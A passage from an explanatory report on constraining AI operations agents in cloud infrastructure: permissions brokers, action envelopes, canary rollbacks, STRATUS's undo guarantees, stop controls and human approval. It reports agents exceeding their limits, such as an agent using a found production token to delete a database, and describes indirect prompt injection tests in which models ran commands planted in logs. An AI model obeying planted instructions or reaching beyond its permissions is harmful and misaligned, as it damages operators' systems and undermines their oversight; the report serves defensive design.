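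Operators also have to choose where to check an agent's actions. A check at the cloud's programming interface, which Yang and colleagues compare to an operating system's system calls, can catch things that a check on the tool would miss. For example, when an engineer changes a virtual machine's pricing type in an infrastructure-as-code file, the change looks like an update, but one of the resulting requests is a deletion.

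None of this helps if the agent has another way in, like the route that bypassed Railway's 48-hour delay.

### Identity, credentials and permissions

A platform accepts or refuses a request based on the identity behind it. If an agent has its own identity, the operator can give it fewer permissions than an engineer has, and can withdraw them during an incident without locking out the engineer. Kiro reportedly had an engineer's permissions instead.

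A separate identity creates a new problem when many people use the same agent. An employee who may not restart the payment service could ask an agent that may. Security engineers call a program that lends its authority to the wrong person a confused deputy. The broker can prevent this by allowing only what both the agent and the user may do:

$$P_{\text{request}} = P_{\text{agent}} \cap P_{\text{user}}$$

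An agent that responds to an alert at night has no user, so its own permissions have to be safe without the second limit.

Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from a lost or forgotten password. If Crane's token had expired an hour after he made it, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. Expiry does little to prevent misuse while the credential is valid, and almost nothing if the agent can renew the credential at any time. A broker that holds the credential and never shows it to the model prevents both leaks and renewal by the agent, though the agent can still misuse any operation the broker will run for it.

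Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions that its task requires. This is hard to do for an agent that investigates incidents, because nobody knows beforehand what the next incident will require. Each time a missing permission delays a repair, the team has a reason to add one, but it rarely has an equally pressing reason to remove one. Platforms also grant permissions that cover many actions at once. For example, permission to restart one copy of the payment service usually also allows the agent to restart all 20.

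One remedy is to divide the work. In STRATUS, a research system that Zhao and colleagues review, the investigating agents have read access only, and a separate repair agent makes changes and can undo them. A mistake during the long, exploratory investigation therefore cannot change anything directly.

Zhao and colleagues would make read-only tools the default for every agent, with stronger controls on tools that run tests and the strongest on tools that make changes. Reading has risks too. A broad log search can be slow and expensive, and an agent can come across passwords, as happened in Kaya and colleagues' trials, or read something that misleads it.

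### When a log contains instructions

Logs often include text from outside the organisation, because many programs record user input when an error occurs. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the contents of a log as text, so it may treat a sentence in the log as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models by placing commands in 32 realistic cloud records and running each case five times. The test software intercepted every command before it could run. When told to investigate and fix problems, the models tried to run the planted command word for word in 0% to 86% of trials, depending on the model. When told to report findings and fix nothing, seven of the models tried in 2% of trials or fewer, but the eighth still tried in 30%.

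Microsoft's filter flagged only one of the 32 cases and Google's flagged none, though both recognised the same text outside a log. Even models that noticed the attack were not reliably safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran it, but in 19% it tried some other dangerous command of its own. Llama 3.3 70B, the most easily misled model, would have needed limits even without an attacker, because it also tried dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs.

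Newer models are now in use, and their rates may be lower. Restricting an agent's tools helps whatever the rate, because an agent that can only read cannot run a planted command, even if it tries to. For agents that can also write, Shah suggests a policy engine that allows reads, refers changes to a person, and blocks general commands and changes to permissions. Shah expects this to stop most of the attacks but did not test it.

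Bilal and colleagues also propose that operators label information by how much the agent should trust it. Approved policies are authoritative, written repair procedures are advisory, and log text that users can influence is untrusted. The agent may use untrusted text to suggest an explanation, but any change based on that text requires an independent check. An attacker who misleads the agent could still trigger any action it may take without approval. Operators should therefore consider what would happen if an attacker chose when each permitted action took place.

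### An action envelope for the payment service

Policy as code means writing the rules in a machine-readable form that software enforces before an action runs. Engineers can review such rules, test them and keep old versions, as they do with programs. An action envelope is a natural thing to write this way, because it consists of named actions, targets and amounts. The payment team's envelope might look like this:

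| Action | What the agent may do without asking | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Restart copies | At most 2 of the 20 in any 10 minutes, and 8 in a day | Refuse |
| Add copies | Up to 30 in total, 50% above the normal 20 | Ask a person |
| Roll back a release | If it is less than a day old and left the record format unchanged, starting with 1 copy | Ask a person |
| Delete storage | Never | Refuse |
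| Change permissions or this policy | Never | Refuse |
| Anything else | Never | Ask a person |

The wording of the restart rule matters. "Any 10 minutes" means a moving window, so a request to restart $r$ copies at minute $t$ passes only if

$$r + \sum_{t-10 < s \le t} r_s \le 2$$

where $r_s$ is the number of copies the agent has already restarted at minute $s$. With fixed ten-minute blocks instead, the agent could restart two copies at 2:29 and two more at 2:30.

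At 2:20 the agent requests a restart of two copies of the payment service in production. The broker verifies the agent's identity and credential and accepts the parameters. The policy engine finds no restarts in the last ten minutes and none that day, so this request brings the total to two and passes. The other eighteen copies keep serving customers during the restart.

Checkout improves a little and then slows again. At 2:26 the agent asks to restart two more copies. The identity, tool and parameters are still valid, but the request would bring the total to four copies, so the broker refuses it. The broker tells the agent which rule applied and that it can try again at 2:30 at the earliest. A well-designed agent would use the four minutes to look for a different explanation, and would find the leak. If the agent had asked to restart 36 copies instead, the request would have gone to a person.

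The ban on deleting storage has to apply to the final requests as well, because a deletion can be part of another change, as with the virtual machine above. The ban is therefore necessary even though the team is unlikely to build a tool for deleting storage.

Policy as code can fail even when the engine applies every rule correctly. Bilal and colleagues point out that a sound check guarantees only the properties it models, so it does not protect against stale evidence, faults in the checker, or equipment that does not do what the request asked. If six copies crashed a minute ago and the engine's data still shows 20 healthy ones, the permitted restart of two copies leaves 12 running instead of 18. The team can require fresh data, but then the agent may be unable to act during incidents that disrupt monitoring. If the policy engine itself fails, the team faces the same choice between letting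 requests through without limits and preventing the agent from acting.

A change can also pass every check without being the one people wanted. Bilal and colleagues give a test for this in networks, where rules often overlap and an operator may not have said which takes priority. If two changes both pass the checks but would send some traffic along different paths, the instruction was ambiguous. They want the agent to ask the operator in that case rather than pick a reasonable default.

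### Rate limits, blast radius and isolation

A rate limit gives people time to notice a mistake. Without the daily maximum, the payment agent could still restart all 20 copies in 90 minutes, and then restart them all again. A limit of one deletion an hour would not have protected PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request.

Blast radius is how much of a system one wrong action can damage. Operators usually limit it to a number or percentage, such as 2 copies out of 20, because software can count copies. But the count can understate the damage. In the October outage, one empty record out of hundreds of thousands was enough to cut off DynamoDB. A percentage limit also needs a fixed starting point. If the payment agent could add 50% to the current number of copies, two requests would raise the number from 20 to 30 and then to 45.

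Limits on an action's consequences come closer to what operators care about. Bilal and colleagues propose allowing an action only if it would affect few enough users, keep critical services reachable, very probably keep response times within target, and leave some of the service's error budget, the amount of failure its targets still allow. Software has to forecast most of these effects, so they are less certain than a count.

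Isolation restricts where an agent's actions can take effect. An agent in a test copy of the payment service can delete everything there without harming a customer, as long as the copy has no connection to production. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but it could reach a production token. Isolation also failed in some evaluations of AI agents in 2026. Because isolation can fail, an operator should also restrict an isolated agent's credentials.

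### A ladder of contracts

An operator has to decide which of these limits go together. Bilal and colleagues answer with a ladder of four rungs, each of which is a contract between the agent and the systems around it:

$$C_k = (T_k, R_k, G_k, U_k, B_k)$$

For rung $k$, the contract lists the permitted tools $T$, the evidence $R$ the agent must collect, the gates $G$ it cannot bypass, the duties $U$ for rollout, rollback and audit, and the budgets $B$.

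| Rung | Tools | Evidence | Gates | Rollout and audit | Budget and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Sources, with their age where known | Redaction, required citations, rate limits | A record of the evidence | Limited tool calls; few false citations |
| Analyst | Also query telemetry and run diagnostic models | Competing explanations and checks for contradictions | Stop rules, escalation, no unsupervised changes | A report that includes rejected explanations | Limited time; realistic confidence |
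| Planner–executor | Also draft changes and run approved safe actions | The exact change, its preconditions and risk, and proof that rollback is possible | Policy checks, required system properties, least privilege | Staged rollout, signed record, observation period | Limited risk and time; quick rollback if service worsens |
| Closed loop | Read continuously and act inside a narrow envelope | What triggered the action and whether service recovered | Strict envelope, constant monitoring, automatic rollback | Signed action log, regular audit of repeated actions | Limited frequency and risk; long-run stability |

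The rungs correspond roughly to L1 through L4 on the scale used so far. Under the contract, a higher rung needs more of everything, including tools, evidence and gates. If an operator moves an agent from analyst to planner–executor only by granting one more permission, the agent has the tools of the higher rung but the evidence and gates of the lower one.

The budgets cover tool calls, the amount of text the model processes, elapsed time and risk. When any budget runs out, the agent has to stop and hand over. This works only if every step uses some of the budget. Bilal and colleagues note that an agent could keep producing empty plans forever if no counter advanced and no stop rule applied.

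The risk budget is the hardest to set. The probability that an action violates a policy or a required property must stay below some small number $\epsilon$. Operators cannot rely on the model's own estimate of this probability, so they have to measure the rate over a stated range of incidents, with an independent judge of what counts as a violation. For a limit of 1%, they need hundreds of trials without a violation in each situation. Bilal and colleagues present the ladder as a template for design and reporting, and do not claim that anyone has validated every part of it at every rung.

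### DeepMind's cooling system

Operators set strict limits on a learning system well before language-model agents existed. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built software that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. The operators learned from the recommendations, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the software could do that itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that followed.

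The system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded combinations in which it had low confidence, checked the rest against limits the operators had set, and chose the permitted combination predicted to use the least energy. It sent those settings from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them.

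These were two of eight safety mechanisms. The others included constant monitoring, a fallback to a neutral state if the system broke a limit, and smooth transfers of control to avoid disturbing the cooling. Operators could switch from AI control to the ordinary rules at any time. Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao say that DeepMind deliberately kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

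DeepMind later took the approach outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live tests at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions based on their measured results. The new controller mostly alternated days with the standard one so that both faced similar weather, and it used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

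Their mathematics separates two kinds of limit that are easy to confuse. A limit on an action, such as a permitted range for a water temperature setting, has the form $x \le a_t \le y$. The software can guarantee it by never choosing a value outside the range. A limit on an effect, such as the highest temperature a sensor may later record, depends on weather, equipment and people, so the software can only predict whether it will hold. The controller therefore left a margin. It kept an action only if

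$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Here $u$ is the limit, $\mu$ is the average prediction of several neural networks, $\sigma$ is how much their predictions disagree, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. The more the networks disagreed, the further the action had to stay from the limit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller switched back to the building's ordinary rules when no safe action remained.

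The payment envelope also contains both limits on actions and limits on effects. The broker can fully enforce "Restart at most two copies", which limits an action, but no broker can guarantee "Keep checkout within its target", which limits an effect.

Later work on cooling supports placing limits outside the learning system. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a controller that first learned by imitation, after which separate software corrected the actions it chose. It overheated equipment far less often than controllers that only lost reward for overheating. The imitation may explain part of the difference, but the result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that, with language models, removing a hazard worked better than warning about it.

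Use of learned control in real data centres has grown slowly. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes it as still in its early stages at production scale, and cites savings of 3% to 5.5% at a site in the tropics. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites 14% to 21% at another. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are a poor guide to what another operator would save, because they are not always comparable. Operators are also wary of handing control to AI. Dubie reports in Network World that 31% of respondents to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) trusted AI to control equipment settings and 16% were comfortable with automated configuration changes.

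### Too tight and too loose

An agent with very tight limits may be safe but not worth running. Google's operators had a similar complaint about the 2016 cooling software. Tight limits can also make an agent less safe, because engineers who keep running into them during an outage may lend the agent their own login, which lets it do anything they can.

A system limited to a few actions can still be useful if they are the right ones. Narya, an earlier system without a language model, predicts failures in cloud machines and chooses from a small set of preventive steps. It has fifteen months of measured results in production, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of that evidence to Narya's narrow range of actions. They expect automation to gain authority through many narrow sets of permitted actions rather than through one agent with general access.

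Bilal and colleagues suggest varying the limit with the change. They score a proposed change $\Delta$ as

$$\text{Risk}(\Delta) = \alpha\,\text{Blast}(\Delta) + \beta\,\text{Novelty}(\Delta) + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage}(\Delta))$$

The risk score rises with the possible damage, the unfamiliarity of the change, and the share of it that the available tests don't check. The agent may proceed if the score is below a threshold and the change passes the policy and safety checks. A small, familiar change could then run by itself, but the same change would go to a person if it touched untested settings. The operator has to choose how to weight each factor. Because the score is a sum, a familiar and well-tested change might pass even if it could do enormous damage, so a fixed cap on damage is still necessary.

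Limits that are too loose are harder to notice, because each permitted action may be harmless alone. Suppose the payment and checkout services each run 20 copies, each copy opens ten connections to a shared database, and the database accepts 500. Each service's agent is allowed to add ten copies. If one agent does, the services use all 500 connections. If both do, the services need 600 and start to fail, though neither agent has broken a rule. Similarly, an agent allowed to read customer records and post to a public status page could make those records public.

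Order matters as well. A network can move from one correct configuration to another and still lose traffic on the way, because its devices do not all change at once. Bilal and colleagues therefore require the safety properties $\mathcal{I}$ to hold in every intermediate state $x_t$:

$$\forall t \in [0, T]: \mathcal{I}(x_t) = 1$$

The October outage broke a condition of this kind, through routine steps in an unlucky order.

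Ten permitted actions give 100,000 possible sequences of five, before counting different targets, amounts and timings, so operators cannot list every bad combination. They can instead set some limits on shared resources, for example by having the policy engine add up the database connections that all pending requests would need. The cooling controller similarly predicted the combined effect of all its settings. These limits catch combinations that nobody listed, but they rely on a forecast or a complete account of who uses the resource.

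Another option is to let only one agent make changes at a time. STRATUS guarantees that its repairs will not leave a system worse off, but only if nothing else is changing the system, its undo operations work faithfully and the risk of each step is bounded. A single-writer rule would have prevented the clash between the database agents' requests only if the second request had also been rechecked against the total. The rule also reduces resilience, which is why AWS ran three Enactors.

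## Checking, reversing and stopping an agent's actions

An action within the agent's permitted limits can still be a mistake. The payment team's rules allow the agent to roll back a recent release, but a particular rollback may not help. Operators find out whether it does by checking the change as it takes effect, and they need a way to reverse or stop it if it goes badly.

### The sequence around a change

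Zhao and colleagues want software to follow the same steps for every change to a running service. It first tests the preconditions, which must be true for the change to be safe. It then previews the change where the platform allows, gets approval if the risk calls for it, and makes the change on a limited scale. Finally, it measures the service against postconditions, which define a healthy service, and rolls the change back if the service fails them.

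A canary release applies a change to a limited part of a service first. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google service that analyses key measurements during a canary release, after which the release process can continue, roll back or alert a person. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in an O'Reilly workbook on reliability engineering, calls the unchanged part of the service the control. Comparing the changed part with the control separates the effect of the change from anything that affects the whole service, such as a surge of customers. Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud.

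In the payment incident, the broker refused the agent's second restart at 2:26, and the agent used the wait to find the leak. It now wants to roll back the noon release. Suppose that memory use on the leaking version starts at 30% and climbs by 0.4 percentage points a minute, and that the payment team has set these conditions:

| Time | Step | Condition for continuing | Result | If the condition fails |
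|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:31 | Preconditions | Release under a day old; record format unchanged; old version available; at least 18 of 20 copies running; no other change under way | All true | Do nothing and call an engineer |
| 2:32 | Preview | Only the version of one copy would change | True | Do nothing and call an engineer |
| 2:33 | Canary on 1 copy | In 15 minutes, memory grows by less than 1 point and at most 1% of payment calls fail | Memory up 0.4 points; 1 call in 450 fails | Return the copy to the noon release and call an engineer |
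| 2:48 | Other 19 copies, in four groups | At most 1% of calls fail in each group | All copies on the old version by 3:10 | Stop extending and call an engineer |
| 3:10 | Postconditions | 99% of checkouts finish within 2 seconds for 15 minutes; queue back to normal | Met at 4:05 | Call an engineer |

The canary's limit applies to the growth of its memory use rather than the level, because a freshly restarted copy of the leaking version would stay below a 50% limit for its first 50 minutes. The best copies to compare with the canary are the two that the agent restarted at 2:20, since they are almost as new. Their memory use grows by 6 points in the same 15 minutes. Checkout's response time would be a poor test at this stage, because 19 of the 20 copies still leak and checkout stays slow even if the rollback works.

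A small canary limits the damage, but it receives little traffic. A fault that affects one payment call in 1,000 has a 64% chance of not appearing in 450 calls. The team can run the canary for longer or on more copies, but meanwhile customers keep abandoning orders.

Preconditions can also become false during the change, as they did for AWS's slow Enactor, so the payment agent should repeat its checks before changing each group of copies. Kubernetes can preview a change by processing the request and returning the result without saving it. This catches invalid commands and unexpected targets, but it doesn't show how the service will behave afterwards.

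### What a success message proves

At 3:10 the platform reports that the rollback succeeded, but checkout is still slow. Suppose 12,000 payment calls are waiting. The repaired service handles 900 calls a minute while 600 new ones arrive, so the queue shrinks by 300 a minute and clears in 40 minutes. The agent then waits another 15 minutes to confirm that checkout stays healthy, and closes the incident 55 minutes after its last command succeeded.

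The queue might never clear. If checkout's retries raised arrivals to 950 a minute, the queue would grow by 50 a minute even though every copy ran a sound version. Engineers call this a metastable failure, which sustains itself after its trigger has gone. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) included one in *SREGym*'s test problems for operations agents. They gave a hotel booking application a very short time limit and up to 30 retries per call, put it under heavy load, and then briefly overloaded its processors. The calls kept timing out and retrying together. Undoing a change does not repair such a failure, so someone has to reduce the load or add capacity. The payment agent may add copies, up to 30, but it would have to ask before limiting retries.

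Automatic health checks can also measure the wrong thing. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a service was running the wrong program. The platform showed every copy as healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The agent kept working only because it also checked whether users' requests succeeded.

Error messages, like success messages, can be wrong. A service may carry out a request but lose its connection before confirming it. If the agent repeats the request, it may charge a customer twice, or restart four copies when it meant to restart two. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UndoBench* by removing the confirmation on 12 tasks. Agents that simply retried caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials with two small open models, and in 58% with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

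The best remedy was for services to ignore repeated requests, which they can recognise if each request carries an identifier. Among trials they could have completed without a fault, agents using the two newer models recovered in 33% when only some services did this and in 97% when all did. Where a service can't recognise repeats, an agent can check the state of the system before retrying. For the same reason, the payment team's broker should count each restart as soon as it sends the command, without waiting for confirmation.

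### STRATUS

STRATUS combines these steps with automatic reversal. It has four agents. The detection agent notices a failure, the diagnosis agent looks for its location and cause, the mitigation agent plans and makes repairs, and the undo agent reverses repairs that go wrong. The detection and diagnosis agents can only read. Ordinary program logic, without a language model, determines which agent runs next.

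Chen and colleagues aim for a property they call Transactional Non-Regression, which means that a failed repair must not leave the system worse than before. To define "worse", they give each state $s$ a severity:

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

The three terms count active alerts, broken service targets and unhealthy machines, and the positive weights set how much each matters. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

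The mitigation agent works in transactions, which are groups of commands that STRATUS keeps or reverses as a whole. It records the starting state, runs its commands and measures severity again. If severity is no higher than at the start, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the starting state. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer at a time.** While one agent makes changes, no other agent does.
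- **Faithful undo.** The undo agent restores the recorded state exactly.
- **Bounded risk.** A transaction has at most $K$ commands, and $K$ is 20 by default.

Let $b$ be the severity when the detection agent first reports the failure. Induction shows that severity is at most $b$ whenever no transaction is under way. This is true at the start by definition. Suppose it is true at some later point. If the next step only reads, nothing changes. If the next step is a transaction, STRATUS keeps it only if severity did not rise. If STRATUS reverses the transaction, the system returns to its earlier state. Severity is therefore still at most $b$ in each case.

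For example, one repair moves programs off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. Another repair installs a bad version, and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The intermediate states, which Chen and colleagues call hidden, are hidden only from the other agents, so customers still experience the severity of 30.

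Meeting the guarantee also does not mean the system has recovered, since an agent that reversed every repair it tried would meet it. The proof assumes that the system does not change while agents read, but the payment leak gets worse every minute even if no one touches it. The proof limits only the harm that the agent's own completed repairs add, as far as the severity score can measure it.

STRATUS keeps a stack of its changes, with the state before each one, so that it can undo them starting with the latest. It rejects any action that can't be undone, or replaces it with one that can. It also blocks interactive commands, which would leave it waiting indefinitely. Without these restrictions, about one command in ten would have hung when STRATUS used GPT-4o.

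Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures. With GPT-4o, it repaired 9 of the 13 failures in AIOpsLab, and the next best agent repaired 6. It repaired 50% of the 18 in ITBench, compared with 9% for that benchmark's own agent. The additional attempts made STRATUS slower, at an average of 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem against 223 for the runner-up. It also cost about four times as much.

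The STRATUS paper also reports tests with parts of the system removed. The full system solved nine of the 13 AIOpsLab problems. It solved only two without retries, and three when it could retry but not undo, because each new attempt began with the changes left by the last. The test was small, but the drop is large. In ITBench, however, undo made no difference. Eight of the ITBench faults disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs, which would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

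Clark and colleagues, some of whom also built STRATUS, later ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90 harder problems. It repaired the failure in 78.5% of runs, the highest rate of any agent they tried, which they credit to its ability to undo actions and retry. Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached 75.6% with the same model. When the test also included brief, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code reached 76.3%. None of these tests measured results in production.

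### When the assumptions fail

STRATUS's lock applies to its own agents, so an engineer or another team's software could still change the same service during a transaction. For example, an engineer might raise the payment service from 20 copies to 30 while an agent is trying a repair. If the repair fails, the agent would return the service to the 20 copies it had recorded, removing capacity that customers need.

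Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this kind of conflict with files and databases. An agent edited a file, someone else edited a different paragraph, and the test software then restored the copy from before the agent's edit. This returned the file exactly to its original state but erased the other person's work. In another test, reversing the creation of a table deleted a row that someone had since added to it. A stricter undo checked for later changes first and stopped when it found them, which preserved the new work. Merging the changes restored the file and kept the later edit, except where the two edits overlapped. After an undo, operators therefore have to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

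Faithful undo can fail even with a single writer. Restoring a configuration does not restore the contents of memory or empty a queue. Some leftovers are minor, like the empty internal table that remained after Waghmare and Sufi deleted a table an agent had created. Others matter, such as orders stored in a format that the old version cannot read. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult when a change affects an application's own data or outside systems. The assumption of faithful undo is hardest to meet if a repair takes down the entire system, since the undo agent may need that system to reverse the repair.

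The limit of 20 commands restricts a transaction's length, but not how much damage it can do. PocketOS lost its database to one request. Chen and colleagues chose the number because success rates stopped improving much after about 15 steps, so it reflects what the agent needs rather than a calculation of risk. Without a limit, an agent could keep other repairs waiting while its list of changes to reverse grew, but if the limit is too low, the agent might have to stop before a repair takes effect.

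### Which actions people can reverse

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the whole earlier state, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. They sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further action makes up for the change at a known cost), hard to recover, and irreversible. Common infrastructure actions differ a good deal in what is left after a reversal:

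| Action | What operators can get back | What they may not get back |
|---|---|---|
| Restart or routing change | Normal service, by starting the copy again or restoring the route | Work held in memory; requests that failed in the meantime |
| Schema change (altering a database's structure) | The old structure | Data from a removed column; new data that does not fit the old structure |
| Deletion | Data that is still in a backup or awaiting final removal | Anything newer than the backup |
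| Disclosure of data | Control over future access, for example by changing leaked passwords | Secrecy from anyone who has read it |
| Sending a message | Sometimes the stored message | Whatever recipients learned or did |

An action's name is often not enough to classify it. Adding an empty column to a database is easy to reverse until programs start to use it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a tool saved a database update permanently before it reported back, so the database's rollback command could not undo it. The update was reversible only because the test software had kept the old value. People also disagree about how to classify actions. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI system's help and gave only 75 of them the same class as the pair's draft list. Most of the other ratings were more severe than the draft's.

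Operators can do more to make deletion reversible than any other action. With delayed deletion, the system hides the data and removes it permanently only after a waiting period. That period has to be longer than people take to notice the loss, and it has to apply to every way the data can be deleted. STRATUS similarly moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, but this fails if the agent can empty the volume.

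To survive a deletion in production, a backup should be kept in a different account, under credentials that the agent cannot reach. A live replica is not a substitute, because it copies deletions too. Restoring from a backup loses whatever changed since the last copy, which can be nearly a day of orders if backups are daily. Operators also have to practise restoring, since an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete.

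Neither method helps with disclosures and messages, so the best chance to prevent harm is before they go out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which software reduced irreversible mistakes by holding outgoing actions in a buffer and checking them before release. The delay is usually acceptable for an email, but less so for an urgent change to network routes.

### Stopping the agent

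Undo reverses actions an agent has already taken, and a stop prevents further ones. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by continuing to act on it.

The first person to notice that an agent is causing harm may not be its owner. If the payment agent starts harming checkout, the checkout engineers will see it, but they lose time if only the payment team can stop it. A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a late one, although an attacker might also want to disable an agent that makes repairs. One reasonable arrangement is to let any on-call engineer stop the agent but only its owners restart it.

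The stop control should be in the broker, which can refuse new requests, withdraw the agent's credentials and cancel pending requests. Telling the model to stop works only if the model complies. Rewinding its conversation is no better. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that removing text from the conversation does not undo file changes or requests already sent.

Stopping an agent can leave a change half finished. One of STRATUS's example repairs shuts down all copies of a service, updates it and starts three copies. If someone halts everything after the first command, the service has no running copies. A stop procedure therefore needs a rule for work in progress, which might be to finish the current step, reverse the transaction or wait for an engineer. Reversal works only if the undo agent is still running.

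The right rule depends on the change being stopped. Suppose someone stops the payment rollback at 2:58, when 11 copies run the old version and 9 still run the noon release. Both versions use the same record format, so the service can run this way for a while, though the 9 copies on the noon release still leak. If the formats differed, each version might fail to read the other's records, and leaving the rollback partly finished would be the worst choice.

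Agents are poor at cleaning up half-finished changes. In Sah and colleagues' tests, retrying after an interruption in the middle of a change never worked. Checking the system before retrying raised the success rate to 26%, but all of those successes came from one task in which the agent could see how far the change had got. In another task, the interruption left a lock file that blocked every later attempt. Restarting an agent from a saved point can also make it repeat actions it has already taken. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews cases of this, including repeated payments. Engineers therefore need a list of completed steps that remains available if the agent stops or is restarted.

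A stop command may also fail to arrive when the network is down. A safer design makes the agent's authority expire unless a service the agent doesn't control keeps renewing it. If each permission lasts five minutes, an agent that loses contact can act for at most five more minutes. In the payment rollback, that would be enough time to start one more group of copies. The software that enforces the expiry has to be on the same side of the network break as the equipment, like the local controls in DeepMind's cooling system.

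The drawback of expiry is that the agent loses its authority during a network failure that it might have been able to repair. A fault in the renewal service could also stop every agent at once, much as expired leases spread the October outage to EC2. Engineers need a second way to log in to the stop control if the usual one depends on the network that has failed.

When an agent is stopped, something else has to run the system. For cooling, the ordinary control rules took over. AWS engineers repaired DNS records by hand and kept the automation off worldwide until they could fix it. But people cannot always match the automation they replace. Google's engineers were much slower than Decider at switching a database, so returning to manual work there would mean longer interruptions. Operators should decide beforehand which services they would slow down or switch off.

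People also need working credentials, current instructions and tools that do not depend on the agent. They need practice using them too, because operators can lose skills they don't use. Few organisations seem to have practised this. *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a small survey of 25 leaders in enterprise technology or security, of whom only four had tested a scenario involving an AI or agent incident.

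A rehearsal should include handing control back to the agent. If engineers raised the payment service to 30 copies by hand, an agent that resumes with its old records may treat the ten extra copies as an error and remove them. Before restarting the agent, the owners have to clear its unfinished plans and its list of changes to undo, and make it read the state of the system again.

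## Human approval and its limits

The payment agent needs a person's approval for any action outside its action envelope. This approval step protects the service only if someone is free to answer, can tell a good request from a bad one, and would refuse the bad one.

### Forms of human involvement

People can supervise an agent before, during or after its actions. The main forms differ most in what happens when nobody responds:

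| Form | What the person does | If nobody responds | In the payment rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Allows or refuses every change | The change waits | An engineer approves the canary and then each group of copies |
| Watching and intervening | Follows the work and stops it if necessary | The change goes ahead | An engineer watches memory and failed calls with the stop control at hand |
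| Handling exceptions | Decides only the cases the agent may not | Routine changes go ahead and exceptions wait | The agent calls an engineer only if a condition fails |
| Reviewing afterwards | Examines finished changes | The change stays | The team reads the record the next morning |

A review of aviation automation by MITRE, a US research organisation, describes a similar distinction, made in 1995, between automation that needs a person's agreement and automation that a person can only veto. A person could not veto an action as fast as the PocketOS deletion in time to stop it.

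Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role that remains for the user:

- operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request
- collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time
- consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences
- approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or wants to do something consequential
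- observer: the user can read the logs and switch the agent off, but has no other influence

Feng and colleagues illustrate the roles with an imaginary agent that is asked to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent has the same model, tools and request in each case. It suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds when the user is an operator, but writes the whole report alone when the user is an observer. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability.

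Capability does affect which role makes sense, though. Feng and colleagues accept that users may make the result worse if the material is too complex for them to follow.

Feng's roles for people do not exactly match levels L0 to L4. A person supervising an L3 system approves every change, so they have more work than Feng's approver. A person's role in an L4 system falls between approver and observer, because people still handle exceptions.

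### The cost in people

Malik's network has about 3,000 incidents a day. If an engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each one, the work comes to

$$3{,}000 \times 10 \text{ minutes} = 30{,}000 \text{ minutes} = 500 \text{ hours}$$

or about 63 eight-hour shifts a day. The ten minutes is an assumption. If each engineer works 220 days a year, the network needs about 104 engineers who do nothing but review.

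A large cloud provider could pay for that, but incidents do not arrive evenly. Shifts spread over 24 hours would put about 21 engineers on duty at a time, and an hour with 300 incidents would need 50. The incidents that the engineers on duty could not review would wait in a queue, during the kind of outage in which delay does the most harm. Even without a queue, a ten-minute review takes twice as long as the five minutes that Malik reports as the average time to resolve an incident without approval.

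Faster reviews would solve the staffing problem, since seven shifts would be enough at one minute per request, but a minute is hardly long enough to open the memory graph. If the 94% accuracy of Malik's recommendations held for every incident, an engineer who reviewed 48 incidents in a shift would also see only about three wrong recommendations.

### What monitoring does to people

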